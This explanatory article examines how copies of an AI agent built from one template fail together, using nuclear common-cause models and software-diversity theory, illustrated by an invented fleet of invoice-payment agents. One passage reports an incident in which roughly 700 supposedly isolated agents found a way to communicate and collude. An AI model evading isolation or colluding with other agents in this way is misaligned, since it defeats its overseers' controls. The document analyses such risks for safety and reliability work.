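# Correlated failure among AI agents that share weights and prompts

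## What copies of an agent share, and what it means for them to fail together

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, and other software carries them out. Firms usually write one configuration and start many agents from it, sometimes thousands, much as a bank runs the same software in all its cash machines. The agents then have the same strengths and usually the same flaws. Correlated failure means that agents that look separate go wrong on the same inputs, often at the same time. Nuclear engineers have long known of the same problem, since a spare pump gives no protection against a cause that disables both pumps. Correlated failure matters for AI safety because several safeguards against a bad agent work best when agents fail separately. These include taking a vote among agents, replacing the bad agent with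 a fresh one, and having one agent check another.

### Weights, templates and copies

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Training produces a fixed set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to any input. Two computers that load the same weights run the same model.

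An agent needs software as well as model weights. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Gradient Institute in Australia, lists what this software adds: code that turns the model's text into actions, a channel that feeds the results back, access to tools, and some form of memory. The agent works in a loop in which the model writes a plan, the software carries out the next step, and the model reads the result and plans again. The operator steers the loop with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before any other text.

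A template is everything an agent starts from: a version of the weights, the system prompt, the tools and the settings. A copy, or instance, is one running agent started from a template, with its own conversation, memory and credentials (the keys and passwords that let it act in other systems). Commercial products already make this distinction under other names. *Claude Managed Agents overview*, Anthropic's documentation of a service for running agents, uses "agent" for the template, which consists of the model, system prompt, tools and skills, and "session" for a copy working on a specific task. Developers create the agent once and refer to it by ID each time they start a session.

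Developers run so many copies mostly because of cost. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) points out that software is easy to duplicate, so a developer can spread the vast expense of training over millions of instances. Speed and accuracy are also reasons. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* cites a multi-agent research system that beat a single agent running Claude Opus 4, since superseded, by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test.

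Those gains come from running many agents, which could in principle differ from one another. But the benefits of diversity have to outweigh the serious advantages of uniformity. Reid and colleagues note that a firm that makes its agents different spends resources and gives up easier maintenance and more predictable behaviour. An operator who has tested one copy thoroughly has also learned a great deal about all of them, and one correction to the template fixes every copy started from it afterwards.

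### Ten thousand payment agents

Suppose a firm runs 10,000 copies of one agent to approve supplier payments. Each copy compares an invoice with the purchase order and the supplier register, then either approves the payment or refers it to a person. One copy approves a forged invoice. When the firm discovers the fraud, it revokes that copy (withdraws its credentials and stops it), but the other 9,999 keep working.

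The firm is invented, but AI agents already do this kind of work. *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a product launched in July whose agents read invoices, match them against purchase orders and execute payouts, asking for human input when a decision falls outside preset limits. *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (Bramwell, 2026) covers a pilot that BILL, Visa and Billtrust announced in October, and reports that it is the first live one of its kind. In that pilot, AI agents initiate and complete payments through suppliers' own portals for invoices the buyer has already approved. The invented firm also leaves the approval to the agent. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to email, procurement and payment systems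 can collapse decades of financial controls into a single identity.

The 10,000 copies have the same weights. If training left the model unable to notice a certain kind of altered letterhead, no copy will notice it. They have the same system prompt, so a loosely worded rule about urgent invoices affects all of them. They use the same tools, so a program that misreads a scanned "1" as a "7" gives every copy the wrong number. They also consult the same data sources. A false account number in the supplier register misleads every copy that looks there, however well the model reasons.

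Copies of an agent also share a provider, the company that trains the model and runs it for customers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 paper on insurance for AI agents, puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80%. It warns that a flaw one of them introduced by accident could spread quickly to every application built on its service. In the payment example, those applications might include the agents used by the firm's bank and its auditors.

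Copies differ in some ways. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and the software usually draws one at random, so two copies can answer the same question differently. Each copy also has its own conversation. One may have spent the morning on invoices from a single supplier, while another has just read a warning about fraud. If the copies keep notes between tasks, their memories diverge too. Each can also hold separate credentials, which lets the firm cut off one copy without affecting the others.

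The protection that random sampling gives depends on the model's output probabilities, which come from the shared weights. Suppose the model approves a particular forgery in 95% of runs. If the firm showed that forgery to all 10,000 copies, about 9,500 would approve it. If the figure were 50%, about half would approve it, and the firm could at least treat their disagreement as a warning. Separate credentials limit how much money one copy can move, but they don't affect how it judges an invoice.

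### Fault, trigger and failure

Dependability researchers have settled terms for what went wrong at the firm. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. A fault is the established or presumed cause. Between the two is an error, a wrong state inside the system that has not yet reached the user. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input or condition activates it. The paper's term for that input is "activation pattern", here shortened to "trigger".

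Suppose the payment agent treats an email thread pasted into an invoice as proof that the supplier has changed banks. That weakness is the fault, the forged invoice with a made-up thread is the trigger, and the approval is the failure. Only one copy failed, because only one received the forgery. All 10,000 copies had the fault before the forgery arrived, and the remaining 9,999 still have it after the revocation.

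The fault can be hard to find. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish solid faults, which an investigator can activate again at will, from elusive ones, which only rare combinations of circumstances activate. They judged most of the faults that remain in large, complex software to be elusive. Random sampling also makes faults harder to reproduce. If the agent approves the forged invoice in seven runs out of ten, an investigator who tries it once on a second copy has a 30% chance of seeing a correct refusal, and could then easily conclude that only the first copy was faulty.

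A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more units from one shared cause. The term comes from reliability engineering, where it has long been used in practice. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* is a manual for collecting, classifying and coding such events.

Shared causes deserve separate treatment because they can change how failures are distributed without changing the expected number. Suppose each of the 10,000 copies has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of carrying a serious fault. The firm should expect about ten faulty copies, and the chance of more than thirty is below one in a million. Now suppose the template has a one-in-a-thousand chance of carrying the fault. The expected number of faulty copies is again ten, so an insurer who looked only at the average would charge the same premium for both fleets, but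 the actual number in the second fleet is either zero or 10,000.

Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes. Engineers describe the mixture with quantities such as the beta factor, the share of a unit's failure probability that comes from causes that make every unit fail at once. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), economists at the US Federal Reserve, apply this idea to fleets of agents in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, and show that when all agents in a fleet depend on one underlying model, expected shortfall cannot fall below a certain level, however large the fleet grows. This limit follows from assuming a shared shock, so the theorem cannot be used to determine how large the shared part is for a given fleet. They describe their numbers as illustrative and leave calibration as an open problem.

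### Cascades, conformity and coordination

Many agents can fail together without a common cause. The remedies differ from case to case, so the terms need to be precise.

Reid and colleagues illustrate common-cause failure with a bank-style fraud-detection system of five specialised agents, all adapted from the same base model. Fraudsters find a pattern of wording that the base model consistently misclassifies. All five agents miss it, and the system reports high confidence because they agree.

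In a cascade, one failure causes the next. The same report describes a manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". A second agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a third rearranges the factory, and a fourth books the trucks. The other agents worked correctly from the forecasting agent's wrong number, though a sensible colleague might have questioned it. Nagaraj and Lee model this kind of contagion separately from common exposure. Dividing a fleet into segments can contain contagion, but it does not reduce the risk from the shared model.

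Conformity means that agents adopt one another's answers. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a panel of agents at a consulting firm is planning a product launch, and one agent argues early and strongly for social media. The others go along with it, and the panel drops trade shows from the plan. If each agent had written its plan alone, some might have kept them. People most often confuse conformity with common-cause failure, since both end in a unanimous wrong answer. But conformity develops during the discussion, whereas the five fraud detectors would have agreed without exchanging a message.

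Deliberate coordination is different again, because the agents act together to pursue a goal. Hammond and colleagues call it "collusion" when AI agents cooperate in settings where people do not want them to. In a 2026 hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, roughly 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and work together, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

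If every copy ran in isolation, receiving only its own invoices and sending out only its decisions, cascades and conformity would stop and coordination would become much harder, but common-cause failure would continue unchanged. A firm that searches its agents' messages for signs of trouble may therefore find cascades, conformity or coordination, but it won't find a shared fault.

An actual incident can involve more than one type of failure. A shared fault may start a cascade, and similarity may also make coordination easier. Researchers have proposed using the similarity between agents to help them cooperate, which is one reason *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar et al., 2024) says shared foundations might be "both a blessing and a curse".

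### Where the concern comes from

That survey, from April 2024, contains an early statement of the problem for language-model agents. Anwar and colleagues argued that because training is so expensive, many deployed agents share similar or identical learned components and may therefore fail together. Their evidence was indirect. Several studies had found that the same jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training) worked on different models. They also asked whether prompting each agent with a different personality or set of ethical principles would be enough to prevent this, and left the question open.

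In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues argued that if a handful of models power most agents, those models become critical nodes in a network, and the agents built on them share failure modes, security holes and biases. Overlapping training data could make this worse, since it gives even different models something in common. In July of that year, Reid and colleagues named the problem "monoculture collapse" and warned that a firm that adds redundant agents for reliability may get several simultaneous failures that look like a consensus.

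At that point the argument rested largely on theory. The Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* has since acknowledged that this was true of the institute's own report, but adds that experiments have started to confirm the pattern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, described the evidence of such failures in deployed systems as limited. Part of the difficulty is that shared failures are hard to see. When every agent approves the same forged invoice with high confidence, the records look like those of a system that is working properly.

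The payment firm is in roughly this position. It knows of one forgery and has revoked one copy, but it does not know whether more copies would have outvoted the one that failed, whether the replacement will approve the next forgery of the same kind, or whether another copy checking the first one's work would have caught the mistake. If the cause was an unlucky random draw, or something peculiar that this copy had read earlier in the day, extra copies would have had a fair chance of helping. If the fault is in the template, they may have added very little. A single approved invoice is not enough for the firm to tell which of these happened.

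## The models engineers use for common-cause failure

When one of two identical emergency pumps at a nuclear plant fails to start, risk analysts face much the same problem as the payment firm. They have to decide what that failure implies for the pump that still works. If the failure came from a deficiency that could have affected every redundant pump, analysts at the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adjust the probability that the pumps will fail together. That adjustment often accounts for much of how serious they judge the event to be. The models they use are more than thirty years old and need little more than multiplication, but engineers built them for machinery, and their numbers come from pumps, valves and diesel generators.

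### Root causes, coupling factors and groups

A common-cause failure has a root cause, which explains why a unit failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why the same cause reached the other units. Suppose a technician fills the bearings of two pumps with the wrong grease. The wrong grease is the root cause, and the coupling factor is that one person serviced both pumps on the same day from the same written procedure.

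Engineers can defend against either the root cause or the coupling. Checking the grease before use protects each pump from the root cause. Having someone else service the second pump a week later makes it less likely that both pumps contain bad grease at once, though either one still could. Engineers can also weaken the coupling by building walls between redundant units, so that one fire can't reach both, or by buying pumps of different designs.

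Root causes are harder to identify than the grease example suggests. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) repeats a case from the NRC's database manual of a pump that failed because of high humidity. Maintenance workers had not sealed its control cabinet properly, and a steam leak later filled the room with moisture. In the terms used for the payment agent, the unsealed cabinet is the fault and the leak is the trigger. If the same crew had also left the second pump's cabinet unsealed, the leak could have stopped both pumps. Plant reports often name only the humidity, so the database usually lists that as the cause.

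*CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) summarises the same manual's four conditions for a common-cause event. Two or more components must fail or degrade at the same plant and in the same system. They must do so close enough together in time to put the success of their safety mission in doubt. A single shared cause and a coupling mechanism must link the failures. The cause must not be the failure of equipment outside the components' boundary.

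The last condition excludes known dependencies from the statistics. If two generators stop because their common fuel tank is empty, analysts can put the tank into the risk model as a separate item. An outage at a model provider and a false entry in the supplier register are dependencies of this kind. The payment firm can list them and work out the effect of each, but it needs a statistical model for the shared flaws that nobody has listed.

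A common-cause component group is a set of components, usually similar, with a high potential to fail from the same cause or causes. NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* takes this definition from a 1998 guide by Mosleh, Rasmuson and Marshall. Deciding which components belong in a group takes judgement. NRC staff propose grouping redundant components if analysts already use the same failure data for them, and add that components from different manufacturers may still share a design. At one plant, they put diesel generators from Fairbanks-Morse and the French firm SACM in one group.

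Different kinds of machines can still share a weak part. In 1998, a motor-driven pump and a turbine-driven pump at the same plant both failed because of their packing, the material that seals the shaft. Agents bought from two vendors could also share a weakness, because both vendors may have built on the same base model.

### The beta-factor model

Suppose the payment firm gives each invoice to three copies of its agent and lets the majority decide. Each copy fails, by approving a bad invoice, with probability p = 0.01. The vote fails when at least two copies fail. If the copies fail independently, the probability that two particular copies both fail is p², and there are three pairs, so the vote fails with probability about 3p², or 0.0003.

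The beta-factor model uses the beta factor, β, to divide p into a shared part, βp, and a part that belongs to each copy alone, (1 − β)p. The vote can therefore fail because the shared cause occurs, or because two copies happen to fail on their own:

P(vote fails) ≈ βp + 3((1 − β)p)²

With β = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.00024, for a total of 0.0012. This is four times the independent figure, even though nine-tenths of each copy's failure probability is still independent of the other copies. With β = 0.9, the total is 0.009, so the firm's three copies are barely more reliable than one.

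More copies reduce only the second term. The table gives the probability that a majority vote fails when p = 0.01.

| Copies voting | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.00124 | 0.00900 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.00101 | 0.00900 |
| 9 | 0.00000001 | 0.00100 | 0.00900 |

Neither adding copies nor changing the voting rule can lower the probability of failure below βp. Even if the firm pays only when all the copies approve, the shared cause makes all of them approve. A vote can therefore reduce the failure probability of a single copy by a factor of at most 1/β, which is ten when β = 0.1 and about 1.1 when β = 0.9.

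The model also gives the probability that a second copy fails on an invoice once one copy has failed on it. This probability is slightly more than β. With β = 0.1, the firm's estimate for the second copy should rise from 0.01 to about 0.11.

The floor depends as much on p as on β, so lowering β can backfire if it raises p. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one firm puts all its testing into a single template and gets p down to 0.002, with β = 0.9. A vote among three copies fails with probability 0.0018. Another firm spreads the same effort over three different agents and gets p = 0.02 for each, with β = 0.05. Its vote fails with probability 0.0021. A developer who can find and repair faults faster in one template than in three may well be better off with copies.

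### Partial failures and the alpha-factor model

In the beta-factor model, a cause affects either one unit or the whole group, but real events often fit neither case. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tabulates 405 common-cause events at US plants from 1997 to 2020, only 69 of which were complete failures of the group.

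The alpha-factor model covers events that disable any number of units in a group. αₖ is the share of the group's failure events in which exactly k units fail. If a group of three has had 100 failure events, of which 96 disabled one unit, three disabled two and one disabled all three, then α₁ = 0.96, α₂ = 0.03 and α₃ = 0.01. These values are not interchangeable with β, which is a share of one unit's failure probability rather than a share of events.

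For a group of three, Ma and Kvarfordt use the generic values α₁ = 0.981, α₂ = 0.0144 and α₃ = 0.0047. With these values, the average event disables 0.981 + 2 × 0.0144 + 3 × 0.0047, or about 1.024 units. If each of the three units fails with probability p = 0.01, an event must therefore occur with probability 3 × 0.01 / 1.024, or 0.0293. About 1.9% of events disable two or more units, which adds 0.00056 to the probability that the vote fails. Two separate single failures add another 0.00028. The total is about 0.0008, nearly three times what it would be if the units failed independently.

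Most of the common-cause part comes from events that disable two units. A beta-factor model with the same share of common-cause failures would give only 0.0007, because it groups those failures into fewer events that each disable all three units. It therefore slightly underestimates the risk when two wrong answers are enough to decide a vote.

### What the nuclear data look like

Idaho National Laboratory maintains the database of common-cause events for the NRC and estimates the alpha factors from it. Its analysts begin with a generic value pooled from many kinds of equipment, then adjust it using the particular component's record. For a group of two units, the current generic α₂ is 0.0205, about half the previous value of 0.0407. At the current value, both units fail in roughly one failure event in fifty.

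| Group of two | α₂ | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Generic value | 0.0205 | Ma and Kvarfordt |
| Turbine-driven emergency cooling pumps at boiling-water reactors, failure to start | 0.0054 | Ma and Kvarfordt |
| Motor-driven pumps, failure to start, all causes | 0.0107 | Ma and colleagues |
| The same pumps, design causes | 0.0152 | Ma and colleagues |
| The same pumps, human causes | 0.0194 | Ma and colleagues |
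| The same pumps, environmental causes | 0.0347 | Ma and colleagues |
| All equipment, extreme environmental stress | 0.219 | Wishart and colleagues |

Starting values vary a good deal with the type of equipment. Ma and colleagues found that the values for pumps and generators are 40–70% lower than the generic one, while those for valves are 20–100% higher. The values for strainers, which filter debris out of cooling water, are two to three times higher. The strainer result is plausible because weed that clogs one intake screen will probably reach the next.

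The last row of the table shows that extreme environmental stress caused 21 common-cause events between 2006 and 2020, against about 64 independent failures. That is a far higher proportion than for ordinary faults. Wishart and colleagues argue that analysts should not treat these failures as random. A surge of debris into a plant's water intake, for example, is an event in its own right that then blocks equipment.

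The estimates are also less certain than their three significant figures suggest. Ma and Kvarfordt's revised edition corrects a mistake about the turbine-driven pumps in one emergency water system. The original count had included plants with only one such pump. A lone pump can't take part in a common-cause failure, but its ordinary failures still lowered the estimate. After the correction, only five plants remained. They had no failures to start of any kind with which to adjust the generic value of α₂, so the estimate rose from 0.0057 to that generic value, 0.0205.

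Estimates for individual causes are even less certain. Wishart and colleagues found that about a quarter of them had an error factor (a measure of the spread of plausible values) greater than 20, and they would treat such estimates as undetermined. They also found that the database lists failures with no known cause as two common-cause events and about 438 independent ones. They suspect this reflects how analysts record events more than any real difference. A firm that logs each unexplained agent error as an independent failure would bias its own records in the same way.

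Common-cause events fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020. The decline is good news, but it leaves less new data, and Ma and colleagues expect estimation to become harder as a result. Their next update, planned for 2026, will use data from 2011 to 2025.

### The effective number of units

Correlation offers a quicker way to judge how much a group is worth. Suppose n units have the same variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ). For independent units it would be σ²/n. The correlated group therefore gives as much information as this number of independent units:

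effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten units with ρ = 0.6 are equivalent to 10/6.4, or 1.56, independent units. Ten thousand are equivalent to 1.67, which to two decimal places is also the formula's upper limit, 1/ρ. When failures are rare, ρ in the beta-factor model is almost equal to β (0.099 when β = 0.1 and p = 0.01), so this limit is close to 1/β, the limit on what a vote can gain.

The effective number is useful for a first judgement, but it depends only on how units fail in pairs. Suppose each pair among three copies fails together on one invoice in a thousand. If the third copy always fails with the other two, the vote is wrong on one invoice in a thousand. If the third copy never does, the three pairs fail on different invoices, and the vote is wrong on three in a thousand, even though the correlation is the same.

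### What carries over to AI agents

The engineers' classification of coupling factors applies well to AI agents. NRC staff list similarities in hardware, design, maintenance, operation and environment, and each has a counterpart in a fleet of agents. All of these counterparts except the environment are part of the template the agents share.

| Coupling factor in a plant | Counterpart for agents | How it could affect the payment fleet |
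|---|---|---|
| Design | The weights | No copy can recognise a certain kind of forgery |
| Hardware and components | Tools and the software that carries out actions | A currency converter rounds wrongly for every copy |
| Operating practices | System prompt and settings | One badly worded rule exempts urgent invoices from a check |
| Maintenance practices | Updates to the template | A faulty update reaches every copy started after it |
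| Environment | Inputs that reach many copies | One fraudster sends the same forgery to the whole fleet |

The coupling factor suggests where to look for a defence, as it does in a plant. Staggering an update, so that some copies stay on the old version for a week, is like servicing the two pumps on different days. It protects against a bad update but not against a weakness in weights that both versions share.

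The nuclear models assume that every unit in a group is equally reliable. This suits copies of an agent better than pumps, since machines with different histories are only roughly equal, and two new copies from the same template are as equal as units can be, at least until their memories diverge. Group size is more of a problem, because Ma and Kvarfordt give alpha factors for groups of up to eight, and a full alpha-factor model of the payment fleet would need 10,000 factors.

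The hardware numbers do not apply to AI agents. For design causes in motor-driven pumps, α₂ is only 0.0152, even though two pumps of the same design have the same design flaws. This is partly because the category includes manufacturing and installation errors, which may affect just one pump. Also, even a flaw in both pumps usually needs wear, load or vibration to cause a failure, and the two pumps seldom fail at the same time.

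Software does not wear out, but it can have design faults. Two copies of a deterministic program in the same state give the same output for the same input, so a design fault that makes one fail makes the other fail too, and β for such faults is close to 1. Nuclear analysts have no settled figures for this case. Ma and colleagues list redundant software among the common-cause problems of digital control systems. In fiscal year 2024 the NRC asked the laboratory to study whether operating records could provide figures for those systems, and the work was still unfinished in July 2026.

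Language-model agents fall between the pump and the deterministic program, because each copy samples its output at random. Their position depends on how failures are spread over the inputs, which reliability researchers describe with a difficulty function. Suppose again that the payment agent wrongly approves 1% of invoices. If it approves the same 1% wrongly in every run, β is 1 and a majority vote of three copies also fails on 1% of invoices. If every invoice has the same 1% chance of being wrongly approved in each run, β is 0 and the vote fails on 0.03%.

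Now suppose that 2% of invoices are difficult, and that the agent has a 50% chance of failing on each of them. Two copies fail together on 0.5% of invoices, so an analyst would estimate β at about 0.5 and expect the vote to fail on about 0.5% of invoices. The vote actually fails on 1%, as often as a single copy does, because the majority is wrong on half of the difficult invoices. The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause makes every copy fail, so it can't represent an input that makes each copy fail only some of the time, and here its estimate is half the true rate.

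β also changes when the inputs change. Suppose one invoice in a thousand has a forged letterhead that fools every copy, and each copy slips at random on 0.9% of the others. Then p is about 0.01, β is about 0.1 and a vote of three fails on roughly 0.12% of invoices. Fraudsters then discover the letterhead, and forgeries rise to 5% of incoming invoices. The template has not changed, but p is now 0.059, β is 0.85 and the vote fails on 5% of invoices.

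This is similar to debris in the water intake, and the advice of Wishart and colleagues seems right for it as well. An attack that exploits a shared flaw is not a random failure, so an average over ordinary traffic will badly understate the risk. The firm would do better to ask separately how often its copies fail together on normal invoices and what would happen if someone looked for a forgery that fools them all. To answer either question, it would have to run several copies on the same invoices and count how often they fail together.

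## Why separately built systems can still fail on the same inputs

Copies of one agent share its faults, so the payment firm might ask another team to build a second agent and pay an invoice only when both approve it. Engineers call this approach design diversity. Suppose each agent approves 1% of the bad invoices it receives. Both agents would approve one bad invoice in 10,000 only if their failures were statistically independent. Engineers hoped for similar gains from N-version programming, in which several teams write programs to one specification and a computer takes the majority output. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that such programs usually do not fail independently, even if the teams work in complete isolation.

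### The Eckhardt–Lee model

Eckhardt and Lee model both the next input and the development of a program as random, because nobody knows in advance which input will arrive or which mistakes a team will make. They treat development as a random draw from all the programs that teams might write to the same specification.

The difficulty function, θ(x), is the share of possible programs that fail on input x. If 30% of them would approve a forged invoice, θ = 0.3 for that invoice. The average of θ over all inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs, is p, the chance that a random program fails on a random input.

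Now draw two programs independently and give both of them input x. Each fails with probability θ(x), and neither draw affects the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². But the firm doesn't know which invoice is coming, so it has to average this over all inputs as well:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

The first term, p², is the answer the firm got by multiplying. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs in practice is equally hard. Independently developed systems therefore fail independently only in that case, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

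They compare this with tossing two similar coins. Each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing tails under one condition and a 0.6 chance under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. Neither coin influences the other, but because both are tossed under the same condition, they both land tails with probability 0.26 rather than the 0.25 expected if the tosses were independent.

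One program's failure is also evidence that the input is hard. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) uses the example of an aircraft, for which landing in wind shear is harder than level flight in calm air. An engineer who knows only that one flight-control program has failed has reason to suspect a hard input, and therefore to think the other program is more likely to fail too. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004), once the first program has failed, the chance that the second fails on the same input rises from p to p + Var(θ)/p.

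### The same average with different spreads

The table shows three populations of programs with the same average failure probability, p = 0.01. In the last two, θ is zero on all the other inputs.

| Where the failures fall | Var(θ) | P(both fail) | Chance that the second fails once the first has |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.01 on every input | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| θ = 0.1 on 10% of inputs | 0.0009 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
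| θ = 1 on 1% of inputs | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 1 |

If 10% of inputs are moderately hard, and two programs each fail independently on 10% of those and on no others, they fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1², or 0.001. This is ten times what it would be if their failures were independent across all inputs, but only a tenth of one program's failure probability, so the second program was worth building. If instead 1% of inputs defeat every program that anyone would write, the probability of joint failure is 0.01 and the second program adds nothing, however different its code looks.

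Even a mild spread in θ can make the independence assumption badly wrong. Eckhardt and Lee gave a hypothetical example in which 98.98% of inputs cause no program to fail and the hardest inputs cause only one program in ten to fail. The average failure probability is 0.0002. A majority vote of five programs reduces it by a factor of about 100, whereas the independence assumption predicts a factor of more than 100,000. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs, compared with five if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee chose these numbers because they had no data on θ, but John Knight and Nancy Leveson soon found the same kind of dependence in real programs.

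### When the teams use different methods

The Eckhardt–Lee model assumes that both teams draw from the same population. A firm can change that by requiring different programming languages, say, or different ways of testing. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model by giving methods A and B separate difficulty functions:

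P(both fail) = pA·pB + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. It can also be negative, and then the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose each method has θ = 0.1 on 10% of inputs and zero elsewhere. If the same inputs are hard for both methods, joint failure is 0.001, as before. If the hard inputs overlap only by chance, 1% of inputs are hard for both, and joint failure is 0.0001, the same as if the programs failed independently. The covariance is negative only when the overlap is smaller than that, which means an invoice that is hard for A is less likely than the average invoice to be hard for B. With no overlap, the programs never fail together. Using different methods doesn't guarantee a negative covariance, because a blurred scan or a skilful forgery will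 probably give both methods trouble.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report one negative correlation in *Modelling software design diversity*, their review of these models. It came from an experiment with deliberately seeded errors, and they call the case "rather a contrived one". They see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

Zero covariance may be easier to get. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*, point out that two systems fail independently if one of them is equally likely to fail on every input, however the other behaves. Suppose the firm's agent comes from the population with 10% moderately hard invoices, and the second check is a clerk who approves 5% of bad invoices at random. Both approve a bad invoice with probability 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005. That is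 half the figure for two agents from the same population, even though the clerk fails five times as often as an agent. But if the clerk approved 20% of bad invoices, joint failure would have probability 0.002, and the firm would do better with a second agent.

In general, a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of two unmixed pairs, one built with method A and the other with method B. This follows because (θA − θB)² can't be negative. A firm that doesn't know which method is better therefore has a good reason to mix them, but a firm that knows A is much better may still prefer two systems built with A.

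Majority votes have no such guarantee. Suppose three separate groups each make up 0.5% of bad invoices. Agent A always fails on the first and second groups, B on the second and third, and C on the first and third. Each agent fails on 1% of bad invoices, but two of the three agents fail on each group, so their majority vote fails on 1.5%, compared with 1% for three copies of A.

### Copies of one template

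The same mathematics applies to copies if the population consists of runs instead of programs. For one template, θ(x) is the chance that a single run fails on input x. The original model assumes that each program either always or never fails on a given input, but *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) notes that a probability can replace this fixed outcome.

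The model assumes that failures on a given input are independent, which suits copies better than it suits teams of programmers. Two copies that receive the same input normally sample their outputs separately, so their failures on that input are independent. For this to hold, "input" must include everything a copy reads, such as its earlier conversation and saved notes.

A persistent failure recurs whenever the same input is tried again, so θ is close to 1. A per-run failure depends on the random sampling in that run, so θ is small. Many inputs will fall between these two cases.

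Suppose the payment agent always fails on 0.5% of bad invoices and has a 0.5% chance of failing on each of the others. Its average failure rate is again about 1%. Two copies fail together on the 0.5% of invoices with persistent failures, plus about 0.0025% of the rest. The second copy catches nearly all the per-run failures but none of the persistent ones.

How far copies duplicate one another depends on how widely θ is spread for a given average:

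ρ = Var(θ) / (p(1 − p))

This is the correlation between the failures of two copies, the same ρ as in the formula for the effective number. It is 0 if all inputs are equally hard and 1 if θ is always 0 or 1. For the agent with both kinds of failure, ρ is about 0.5, so even a large number of copies is equivalent to at most about two independent ones. When 10% of inputs have θ = 0.1, ρ is only 0.09 and the limit is about 11 independent copies.

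Repeated runs of real agents show that failure rates can vary widely between tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent that attempted each of two programming tasks ten times. It solved one task nine times and the other only once, which suggests failure probabilities of θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.9. If those estimates were exact and one of the two tasks were picked at random, two runs on it would both fail 41% of the time, compared with 25% if failures were independent.

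Their larger collections show the same pattern. One contains 67,074 runs by a single model on 6,306 programming tasks, or about 11 runs per task. Although 52% of the runs failed, only 27.6% of the tasks had both a success and a failure. If all the tasks had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have produced both outcomes on 99.8% of them. In another collection, which covers 17 models, about 70% of the variance in outcomes was between combinations of model and task, rather than between repeated runs of the same combination. Some of that 70% comes from differences between the models, but task difficulty seems to account for most of it. If ρ for a single template were 0.7, any number of copies would be equivalent to at most 1.4 independent ones.

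These results are still compatible with many per-run failures. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined two smaller models that had each attempted 500 tasks ten times, and found mixed results on 40.6% and 34.8% of the tasks. Some of the unmixed tasks must also have an intermediate θ, since an agent with a 10% chance of failing has a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) argues that many agent failures come from random sampling rather than lack of ability. All this evidence concerns whether agents complete tasks. The spread could be very different for a payment agent that fails once in a hundred times, or for an agent's rare harmful actions.

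The firm can measure the spread for its own agent much more easily than a software company can for programs. Littlewood and colleagues thought θ(x) would seldom be measurable, because estimating it for even one input takes many independently written programs. With a template, the firm only has to run the agent again. It also doesn't need to estimate θ for each invoice. If it runs the agent twice on each of a large sample of bad invoices, the share on which both runs fail estimates E[θ²]. Repeated runs would also help it judge whether a replacement for a revoked copy is likely to fail on the same invoice.

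### Particular pairs and shared influences

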